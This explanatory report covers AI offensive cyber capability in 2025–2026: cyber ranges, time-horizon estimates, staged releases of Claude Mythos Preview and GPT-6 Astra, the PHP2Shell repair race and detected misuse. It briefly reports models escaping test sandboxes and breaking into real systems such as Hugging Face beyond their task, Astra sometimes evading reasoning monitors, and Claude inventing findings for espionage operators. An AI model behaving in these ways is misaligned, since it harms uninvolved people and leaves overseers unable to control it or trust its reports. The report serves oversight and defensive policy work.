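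Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same amount to the score. A score therefore depends partly on how much the tester spends, and an attacker with more money could get further with the same model.

Models soon went from completing ten of the 32 steps to completing the whole chain. In a long chain, small improvements in reliability at each step greatly raise the chance of finishing. If each of 32 steps works 90% of the time, and one failure ends the attack, the chance of completing them all is 0.9³², or about 3%. At 95% per step it is 19%, and at 99% it is 72%. Real agents can often recover from a failed step, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how a model can go from almost never finishing to finishing often without a comparable jump in skill.

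In April 2026, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten by the end of the month, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In May, AISI reported that a version of Mythos Preview saved later in its development had succeeded in six of ten. It was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5's latest result on The Last Ones was three of ten.

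Ten attempts are too few to rank models precisely. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable and had nine successes between them, the newer one would still do at least this much better about 18% of the time. However, AISI found the newer version stronger on other cyber tests too. A developer that tests an early version may therefore underestimate the model it releases, even if the name stays the same.

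### Time horizons

A range tests whether a model can complete one particular attack. To follow progress over several years, AISI also estimates a model's cyber time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a set rate of success. The length of a task is the time a human expert would need for it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, sets the rate at 80% and allows 2.5 million tokens per task. Under those conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes, meaning that it would succeed four times out of five at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if they resembled the tasks in AISI's collection.

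These are self-contained exercises in skills such as working out how a program operates and breaking into websites. AISI timed experts on more than a third of them and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It then compares each model's success rates with the lengths of the tasks and fits an exponential curve to the results for the most capable models at each date:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then, and d is the doubling time in months. In November 2025, AISI estimated d at eight months. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 had fallen to 4.7 months. The horizon grows about 2.8-fold in a year and eightfold in two years if it doubles every eight months, compared with about 5.9-fold and 34-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months.

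The estimate comes from a small number of models, but leaving out any one of them still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's data on software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months over a similar period. The research firm Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals, estimated 5.7 months for cyber tasks since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus gave Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex a horizon of about three hours, but at a 50% success rate, which gives a longer horizon than 80% does. The studies' horizons aren't directly comparable, and their rough agreement about the pace is more informative.

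Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than the trend predicted, though AISI could not say by how much. A horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 80%, so testers can't locate it precisely if the model hardly ever fails. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours. Of the six tasks that take eight hours or more, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate horizons at all. The limit keeps the measurements comparable but makes the models look less capable than they are.

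Meserole, the head of the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress in June that these models were not a sudden jump. He wrote in *The AI Security Landscape* (2026) that researchers had forecast in early 2025 that models would reach 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, by early 2026. Leading models scored about 80% at the start of that year, and Mythos Preview later scored 93%. Meserole also noted that AI systems had been finding previously unknown flaws in real software since 2024.

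The history supports Meserole's conclusion that policymakers should have been better prepared. But the benchmark is weak evidence that there was no jump, because it tests general programming ability and its scores can't exceed 100%. AISI's cyber tasks are more direct evidence, and on those the two models clearly exceeded the trend. In May, AISI did not yet know whether the models were an exception or the start of faster progress.

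### Zero Energy

AISI expected its next range, Zero Energy, to remain difficult for some time. It spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Zero Energy simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has no weak route deliberately built in for models to find.

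AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every run that finished when AISI used the Zero Energy range for the first time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so the results do not apply to the public versions.

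| | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Small, weakly defended company network | Industrial control system | Company network with stronger security |
| Deliberately planted route | Yes | Yes | No |
| People defending it | None | None | None |
| Reported result | Mythos Preview: 6 of 10 | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 |
| Date of report | May 2026 | May 2026 | December 2026 |

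Many reports led with GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Some coverage contrasted the five hours with AISI's five months of work. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI spent those months building the network, not breaking into it, and that the test did not include human attackers.

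How the models got in may matter more than how long they took. AISI said that both carried out "original and experimental security research", forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools. It had not seen this in its ranges before. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's judgement that the models had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, which concerns attacks on hardened targets.

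However, a configuration error gave the models more access to the company's internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they started in much the same position as an intruder who already had a foothold. The result is therefore better evidence that they can move through a network than that they can break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two abilities separately in the next version.

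Twelve successes in 12 attempts would be unlikely if the true success rate were below about 78%. But this figure applies only to one network with one configuration error, and repeating the test wouldn't show how many other networks the model could defeat. Zero Energy is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so an attacker has fewer ways in but less to search through.

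Without waiting for a more realistic test, the NCSC told organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of frontier models had changed the risk for all of them.

### Which steps become cheaper

A model that completes a cyber range may still make little difference to attackers if they could already do the same work cheaply. Google DeepMind's method, which Rodriguez and colleagues published in March 2025, therefore starts with the cost of an attack and identifies where AI would lower it.

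The DeepMind team assembled seven typical patterns of attack from records of real incidents. It divided each pattern into stages, from gathering information about a target to achieving the attacker's final aim. For each stage, the team considered the time, labour and expertise required, and how easily attackers could repeat the stage on a large scale. It concentrated its tests on the bottlenecks, the stages where attackers struggle to go further and defenders have a good chance of stopping them.

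As an invented example, suppose an attack has four stages that take a skilled person 2, 40, 5 and 3 days, or 50 in all. If AI makes the 40-day stage ten times faster, the attack takes 14 days. If it instead makes the other three stages ten times faster, the attack still takes 41 days. A model could therefore do very well on a test of the shorter stages and have little effect on attacks.

Rodriguez and colleagues compare their set of attacks to the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation. Testers can estimate the cost of the same attacks with each new model and see how far it has fallen. But attackers will switch to whichever attacks AI has made cheapest, just as shoppers respond to changing prices, so a set based on past attacks will miss some of the change unless testers keep updating it, as the DeepMind team proposes.

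Cheaper attacks can also change who becomes a target. Meserole expects attackers to focus more on small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government, which often have weak defences but may not have been worth a skilled attacker's time. To take another invented example, an attack that would earn $5,000 isn't worth $20,000 of expert labour, but it is worth carrying out if a model can do the work for $200. The number of victims could then rise sharply without attacks becoming more sophisticated.

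The method is harder to apply than a pass mark, because estimating the cost of each stage for human attackers requires some judgement. The costs that AISI and RAND report are a start, but they cover only the use of the model, not the work of choosing victims, avoiding arrest and turning stolen data into money.

The DeepMind team used its method to create 50 challenges. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12 of them, but none of the 12 hardest. That result is now outdated, but the team's criticism of other tests is more relevant today. The team found that those tests focused on finding and exploiting flaws, and neglected how AI might help attackers stay hidden and keep their access to a system.

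### What the ranges leave out

Models had no reason to stay hidden in The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, which had no active defenders or defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alert. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no team watching the network and responding.

In a test without defenders, repeated failure matters far less than it would in a real attack. A model that succeeds in 30% of independent attempts has an 83% chance of at least one success in five. If defenders detected half of the failed attempts and permanently shut the attacker out, the chance of success would be only about 46%, however many times the model tried. These tests don't measure how often defenders would detect a model, so neither figure can be applied to a real company.

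Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders, and AISI has said it will add active defences to its ranges. Such tests cost more, and their results depend on the defenders' skill as well as the model's. A model might beat an overworked team at a small hospital but lose to the security staff of a large bank. Tests of attack alone also leave out the help AI can give defenders.

Other tests aim for more realistic targets. The security company Irregular gives models current, off-the-shelf software with no planted flaw and no published solution. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model found and exploited flaws in widely used kinds of system, including databases and mobile operating systems. It did worse against hardened targets, in long tasks and when it had to make quick decisions. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the newer model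 did substantially better but still solved none of the hardest challenges. Irregular's tests can therefore still measure progress, unlike Zero Energy.

Most government and company cyber ranges are closed to outsiders. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, offers an open set of ranges so that other researchers can run and check such tests. In its tests, leading AI systems could already exploit real web flaws, move through company-like networks and get past some defences on individual machines.

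Harder tests take time to build, and models improve in the meantime. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it more than doubles during the five months that AISI needed to prepare Zero Energy. Mythos Preview had already completed every task in CyBench, a widely used benchmark. In July, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported that models were advancing faster than their benchmarks as a US deadline for new testing standards approached.

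A test that every new model passes shows only the minimum each can do. It can still be informative if testers record more than success or failure. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both had perfect records on Zero Energy, but the newer model needed less than half as much time and money. That reduction matters more than another perfect score to someone following the DeepMind method.

Real attacks haven't closely followed these results. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. By late November, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC said none of the weaknesses involved were new and the attackers'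 tools gave them no abilities that typical attackers had lacked. AI had made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. RAND's modest challenges may therefore resemble most current attacks more closely than Zero Energy does, though Zero Energy gives earlier warning of what well-defended organisations may face.

### Tests that reached real systems

Simulated attacks are safe only if the model can't leave the simulation. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real outside systems during security tests. In most cases they used basic methods, such as logging in with exposed passwords.

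Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real systems. It had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In its September assessment, Anthropic said the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

AI models have also reached real systems for reasons other than misconfiguration. In July, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its models escaped a sandbox and breached Hugging Face* that OpenAI's models had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose, because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents used it to act against real people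 and systems, which was not part of their task.

After pausing its riskiest cyber tests, AISI tightened limits on internet access, added monitoring of tests as they run, and reviewed how it designs them (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, AISI, 2026). It then resumed most of its work at the start of October. That month, American agencies led by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency published guidance on securing test environments, which also recommended independent testing. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls it the government's most detailed guidance on the subject, but developers don't have to follow it.

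Telling a model that it is in a simulation is no substitute for isolating it, and may even add to the danger, because a model that believes its target is fake has less reason to hold back if the target is real. Isolation does make a test less realistic, since an attacker would normally be able to look things up and download tools. AISI kept internet access off throughout the Zero Energy tests, which is one reason to treat the results as a lower bound on the models' abilities. When AISI misconfigured the range, the error gave the models a head start, but they could not reach anyone outside because they had no internet access.

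## Staged release of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to offer the model to the general public. It gave access to organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra widely but kept the most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers. Both companies used staged release, in which a developer starts with users it trusts and widens access later.

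### Project Glasswing

Anthropic named its programme Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, and more than 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

Anthropic staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. They then found that it could discover zero-days in major operating systems and browsers and exploit them on its own. Anthropic chose to hold the model back rather than sell it. Its safety policy, which has no cyber threshold, did not require this, as Anthropic noted in the model's system card.

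By the time of the announcement, Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of zero-days, many of them critical. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, even though automated tests had run the line of code containing it five million times. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of a machine. The maintainers of the three projects fixed these flaws.

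For many unpatched flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the full description of the flaw. Attackers cannot work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can check that it matches the hash and confirm that Anthropic knew of the flaw in April.

### From finding flaws to fixing them

Anthropic's update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

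Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects.

| High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source projects, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | about 530 |
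| Patched | 75 |

About nine in ten of the flaws that people checked were real, and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. If the same rates held for the unchecked ones, the scan found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Security firms, or sometimes Anthropic's own staff, reproduced each flaw and reassessed its severity before reporting it, although some maintainers asked for the raw findings. Maintainers were already receiving many worthless AI-generated reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

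Maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws reported to them, partly because many of the reports were recent. By convention, whoever finds a flaw waits 90 days before publishing it, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Anthropic said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but if that average covers only flaws already patched, the true delay will be longer.

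Companies can move faster on their own code. In three weeks, customers of a separate Anthropic product used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. OpenAI described the same problem in June, saying that its models found flaws faster than defenders could fix them, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with Patch the Planet and full GPT-5.5-Cyber release* (2026). OpenAI's Patch the Planet initiative pays for security engineers to check findings before they reach maintainers and to help write the patches. OpenAI lists more than 30 open-source projects that have committed to taking part, including Python and cURL.

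Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing in June, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, the company said it had not yet developed the safeguards needed for a general release of such a model. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public one week later. Fable's filters may have been nearly ready by 2 June, but the company gave outsiders very little time to examine its change of position.

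### The Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which was still in development. Because the Critical level requires safeguards during development, OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It had already paused some training for two weeks after other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July, and it did not restart one large run until 28 August.

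OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model two days later. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human intervention, it can find zero-days and develop working exploits of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems.
- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out a novel cyberattack from start to finish against hardened targets.

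Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The score was weak evidence for either condition, because the model was told about each flaw, given its fix, and awarded full credit if any of five attempts succeeded completely. A model that succeeded 60% of the time would get full credit on about 99% of such tasks. Astra also knew some of the answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a case in which it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different old one that it remembered.

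OpenAI therefore built a newer test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, while writing much less text. It also found and used two zero-days outside the test. This finding is more relevant to the first condition than any score on known flaws.

The most direct evidence came from tests on widely used, hardened software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and common research tools, then supervised it without suggesting ideas. Astra broke out of a browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the usual defences. Breaking out of the official version took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra started from an ordinary account and took full control of a hardened operating system within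 12 hours.

In Irregular's tests, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found zero-days affecting browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular gave Astra no internet access, whereas OpenAI gave it web access and up to 64 helper agents, so their results may differ because of the test conditions as well as the choice of targets.

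OpenAI's explanation of the rating closely follows the first condition. The evidence shows that Astra could exploit some hardened systems by itself. It is a matter of judgement whether one browser and one operating system, together with Irregular's findings, amount to "many", and counting them as many was the cautious choice. There was less evidence for the second condition in September. Astra had completed nine of Irregular's ten long attack scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 59%, but these were simulations. Later in the year, Astra solved the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy range, which supported the rating more directly.

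### What the safeguards protect

OpenAI planned for two dangers: a person could misuse Astra, or the model could attack a system without anyone asking it to.

| Protected | Main safeguards |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Encryption, tighter access controls, limits on data leaving the network, and alerts for attempted theft |
| Internal use | Alignment tests that a model must pass first, a restricted initial rollout, and monitoring of all work in which Astra uses tools |
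| Public access | Training to refuse harmful requests, classifiers, monitoring that can pause a task, and restrictions or bans for risky accounts |
| Access for vetted cyber users | Identity checks, extra account security, continued monitoring, and blocks on the most dangerous requests |

In tests with prompts designed to defeat its training, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even at an 8.5% success rate, ten independent attempts would work at least once about 59% of the time. The test deliberately left out the classifiers and account checks, so it doesn't measure how often a member of the public could get past all the safeguards. Four outside red-teaming companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own testers, who could read the model's reasoning and the internal safety rules, did find new ones, and the company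 added protections against them.

The protections against Astra acting on its own depend partly on monitoring its written reasoning. In *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring had become less reliable. Astra's reasoning revealed less incriminating information than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. It seemed less likely to misbehave, though. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs without production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI later added a caution to the system card that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

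### Trusted access for defenders

At launch, the public could use Astra for defensive work such as checking code for security flaws, but not for creating exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. This distinction is difficult for professionals to work with because defenders often have to show that a flaw is exploitable before colleagues will treat it as urgent, and the code used to show this may also help an attacker.

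OpenAI manages access through Trusted Access for Cyber, which it also calls Daybreak. Organisations can apply for their teams, and individuals can apply after verifying their identity. OpenAI first gave Astra's advanced functions to a small group of testers, with wider access to follow through a version called Daybreak Blue. Individual users must turn on stronger account security, because someone who steals a vetted account also gets its privileges. OpenAI restricts access for organisations and countries it considers high-risk.

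Astra does far more for users with Daybreak Blue than for those with ordinary access. In tests, its completion rate rose from 2.4% to 92% for requests to write code demonstrating an exploit, and from 7.4% to 76.9% for simulated attacks on a client's systems. In a separate test of arbitrary cyber requests, many outside the programme's purpose, it fully completed only 3.5% even with Daybreak Blue, so the remaining filters still block a great deal. But the decision to admit someone to the programme matters far more than any small adjustment to a classifier.

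GPT-6.2 Astra made attacks cheaper, as its runs on Zero Energy showed, so that decision matters more. Defenders can check more software for the same budget, but someone who gains access by deception can also attempt more attacks.

Anthropic has moved towards a similar system. On 6 October it divided its Cyber Verification Program into three levels of access, so that security professionals can apply for the level their work requires. Glasswing's members move to the Specialized Access level.

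### The case for letting defenders go first

A head start for defenders has lasting value even if attackers soon get equally good models. Someone will eventually find many of the flaws that these models can find. If defenders find a flaw first, they can fix it for everyone who installs the update, before an attacker finds it and keeps using it in secret. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models comparable to Mythos Preview within six to 12 months of June 2026, and some might release them without safeguards.

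The head start helps only if it lasts long enough for defenders to find a flaw, write a patch and get users to install it. The average time to write one patch can understate the delay, because reports form a queue. In an invented example, a small team that can fix two serious flaws a week receives 100 reports at once and needs 50 weeks to fix them all. By then, on Anthropic's estimate, attackers may well have a comparable model. A patch can also help attackers, who can find the flaw by comparing the old and new code. Finding flaws faster than people can repair them may increase the danger if the details leak.

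The head start can also be shorter than the developer expects. By the end of April, within weeks of the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview's first result on one of AISI's cyber ranges.

Smaller organisations have another reason to object. After the June expansion, Glasswing had about 200 partners, while Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The choice of partners partly answers this objection, because fixing a flaw in Linux or Firefox protects a village school as well as a bank. But those fixes don't protect software that only the school uses, or help a school that has nobody to install updates. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access to Daybreak for defenders with few resources, but that won't be enough for organisations that lack staff.

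Private companies also decide who counts as a defender. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among Glasswing's first partners, and their cloud services sell access to Anthropic's models. Including them makes sense because so much of the world depends on their software, but a rival that Anthropic left out could reasonably ask for published criteria and a way to appeal. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body of companies and governments might eventually be best placed to run such work. Such a body would reduce the conflict of interest, but it would still have to turn some applicants away.

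### The race to repair PHP

In October 2026, defenders had to repair two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. Either flaw could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that the security firm Calif found the first in August with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit OpenAI paid for through Patch the Planet. Google's Wiz team found the flaws independently some weeks later, using models from both Google and OpenAI.

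*PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers noticed several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but the maintainers left them unfixed because nobody could exploit them. Calif then used AI to develop working attacks. If this happens often, defenders will have to return to old bugs that they had reasonably judged harmless, which will lengthen the repair queue further.

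The defenders planned to publish the details on 22 October, but The Hacker News reports that the details leaked two days early. The EU's cyber agency and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to take systems offline, and many did. PHP released its patches on 21 October.

Attackers may not have needed the leak. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first exploitation attempts to 17 October, three days before the leak, and says mass activity began shortly after the patches came out. Either someone had passed on the information earlier or someone else had found the flaws. The second explanation is plausible because Wiz found them independently.

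OpenAI presented the case as proof that AI can find such flaws before criminals do. Calif was more cautious, saying that it had used only generally available models and that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the choice of model. Defenders were ahead because someone had paid experts to look for the flaws. Withholding the most advanced models could not have stopped a skilled attacker with an ordinary subscription from finding them, so the case offers only limited support for staged release.

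That lead of about two months was nearly too short. Eser Deniz, who runs a small web business, describes in *php2shell* (2026) how he secured more than 300 websites in 24 hours. He already had a list of each server's PHP version and tools for updating the servers automatically. Many operators have neither, and Arghire notes that many servers ran outdated versions. For some of those versions, PHP published only minimal source-code fixes, which take some skill to apply.

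The damage seems to have been limited at first. Adrian Sanabria, a security analyst, wrote on 26 October that attackers had reached decoy servers but that he knew of no real breaches. The flaws were hard to exploit, and the public attack code he had seen did not work. He wrote that "we lucked out", but only "so far". Deniz describes a contest with a $2,000 Bitcoin prize in which someone broke into an unpatched server in about 19 hours and then published the method. On 30 October, Whittaker judged that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. Five days later, the headline of Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, described an attack combining the flaws as ravaging servers, so the damage may no longer have been limited.

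By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The number of successful attacks can't answer this, because the shutdowns and rapid updates may have kept it low. Operators had to decide whether to shut down without knowing the outcome. If closing a site for a day costs $1,000 and a break-in would cost $100,000 (again, invented figures), closing is worthwhile whenever it lowers the chance of a break-in by more than one percentage point. Working attacks existed and no patch was available, so many operators could reasonably have thought that closing would do so. The same calculation could favour staying online for a hospital whose patients depended on its website.

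## Misuse that developers have detected

When attackers use a commercial AI model, the company that runs it has a record of their requests. Developers use these records to find and ban malicious users, and several publish accounts of the most serious cases. The accounts describe attacks on real victims but do not compare them with similar attacks carried out without AI.

### From a suspicious request to a ban

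Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a six-step process for handling misuse. Anthropic first identifies an account through automated tools, its enforcement staff, outside partners or public reports. Investigators review the activity to work out what the person was doing and how, and attribute it to a particular group where the evidence allows. Anthropic then bans the accounts, uses the findings to improve its classifiers and policies, and shares the findings with governments, other companies or the public when it considers them relevant.

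Investigators can review weeks of activity together, along with clues about who is behind it, so they may find an attack that a classifier missed.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. For cyberattacks, it defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they would have without it. It judges this by speed, scale and depth, which are roughly how fast the attacker works, how many victims they can handle, and how far they get into each victim's systems and data. Investigators can't observe how much harm the attacker would have caused without AI, so they always have to estimate it.

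### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes the best-known case. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. In the ten days after detecting the campaign, the company banned accounts as it identified them, alerted affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

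The attackers had deceived Claude about the purpose of the work and built software that ran many copies of it together. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the human operator needed two to ten minutes to review the findings and approve the attack.

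If people did 10 to 20% of the work and Claude's share took them no time, each person could do the work of five to ten. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, similarly said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. Both figures are Anthropic's own estimates, and neither seems to include building the software, which people had to do and Klein called the hardest part. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to spend some of the time they had saved checking its results.

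### What outside experts doubted

Many security specialists complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces of an attack. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that, without them, defenders couldn't tell whether the same attackers had broken into their systems too. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others.

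Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the attackers' techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. This is a weak objection to Anthropic's main claim, that the attack took little human labour. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, made the more serious objection that Anthropic had not shown which tasks AI had sped up and which the attackers could have done as well with standard tools. Without that information, the 80 to 90% figure measures how much of the work the attackers gave to Claude, which may greatly overstate how much Claude helped them.

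Others suspected self-promotion. One consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* called the report "90% Flex 10% Value", and TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* mentions the theory that it was marketing. Anthropic benefits if people think its models are powerful. But it also had to admit that its product had helped spies break into government agencies, and it volunteered that Claude had invented results, which makes the model look less capable.

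Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, wondered why a Chinese state group would use an American model whose maker was likely to notice. She suggested that the attackers wanted publicity, but they may simply have wanted the best tool available. This kind of evidence misses attackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers, because they leave no record with any developer.

### Espionage and extortion in 2026

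Anthropic's September 2026 report addresses some of these complaints. It includes indicators of compromise for several operations, and outsiders had already documented parts of one, a Russian-speaking espionage campaign. Anthropic says the campaign is consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to the Russian state. Microsoft had described one of the campaign's methods in July.

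The main criminal case involved people Anthropic suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it unless the victim pays. The table sorts some of the findings by Anthropic's three measures.

| | State-linked espionage | Criminal extortion |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and rebuilt it if so | One breach went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours |
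| Scale | More than 20 organisations targeted; hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data extracted and organised | Data from about 200 client organisations stolen through one software provider |
| Depth | Days of analysis of stolen drone software revealed its suppliers and an unannounced product | AI worked out systems that the operators often didn't understand themselves |

The espionage group could probably have done most of this without AI, so AI mainly saved it labour. Defenders normally slow such a group down by learning to recognise its malware, which forces it to build something new. If AI agents do the rebuilding automatically, detection delays the group much less. Anthropic writes that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get past new detections faster than defenders can produce them. It doesn't report how long a rebuild took before and after the group adopted AI.

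AI also replaced some of the knowledge the criminals would have needed. They often gave it a general goal, such as finding customer data, and left it to explore the victim's network and write the necessary programs. In one operation, they gained access to accounts at more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work. Some criminals also stole their victims' access to Claude and used it for further attacks. The victims paid for the computing, and the activity appeared under their names, which makes such misuse harder to detect.

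The times in the report are striking but hard to interpret, because Anthropic selected its most notable cases, and the fastest of many break-ins would look fast even without AI. To show that AI sped up such attacks, Anthropic would need to compare the usual times of attackers who used AI with those of similar attackers who didn't. Controlled trials can provide that comparison, but only with volunteers and simulated targets.

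Anthropic's own cases only partly support its conclusion that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Two members of a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about 50 organisations were undergraduates, but one of them had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. A better example is a lone political activist who targeted 42 organisations and got into at least 14. That is a lot for one person, though Anthropic gives little evidence of how skilled the activist was beforehand.

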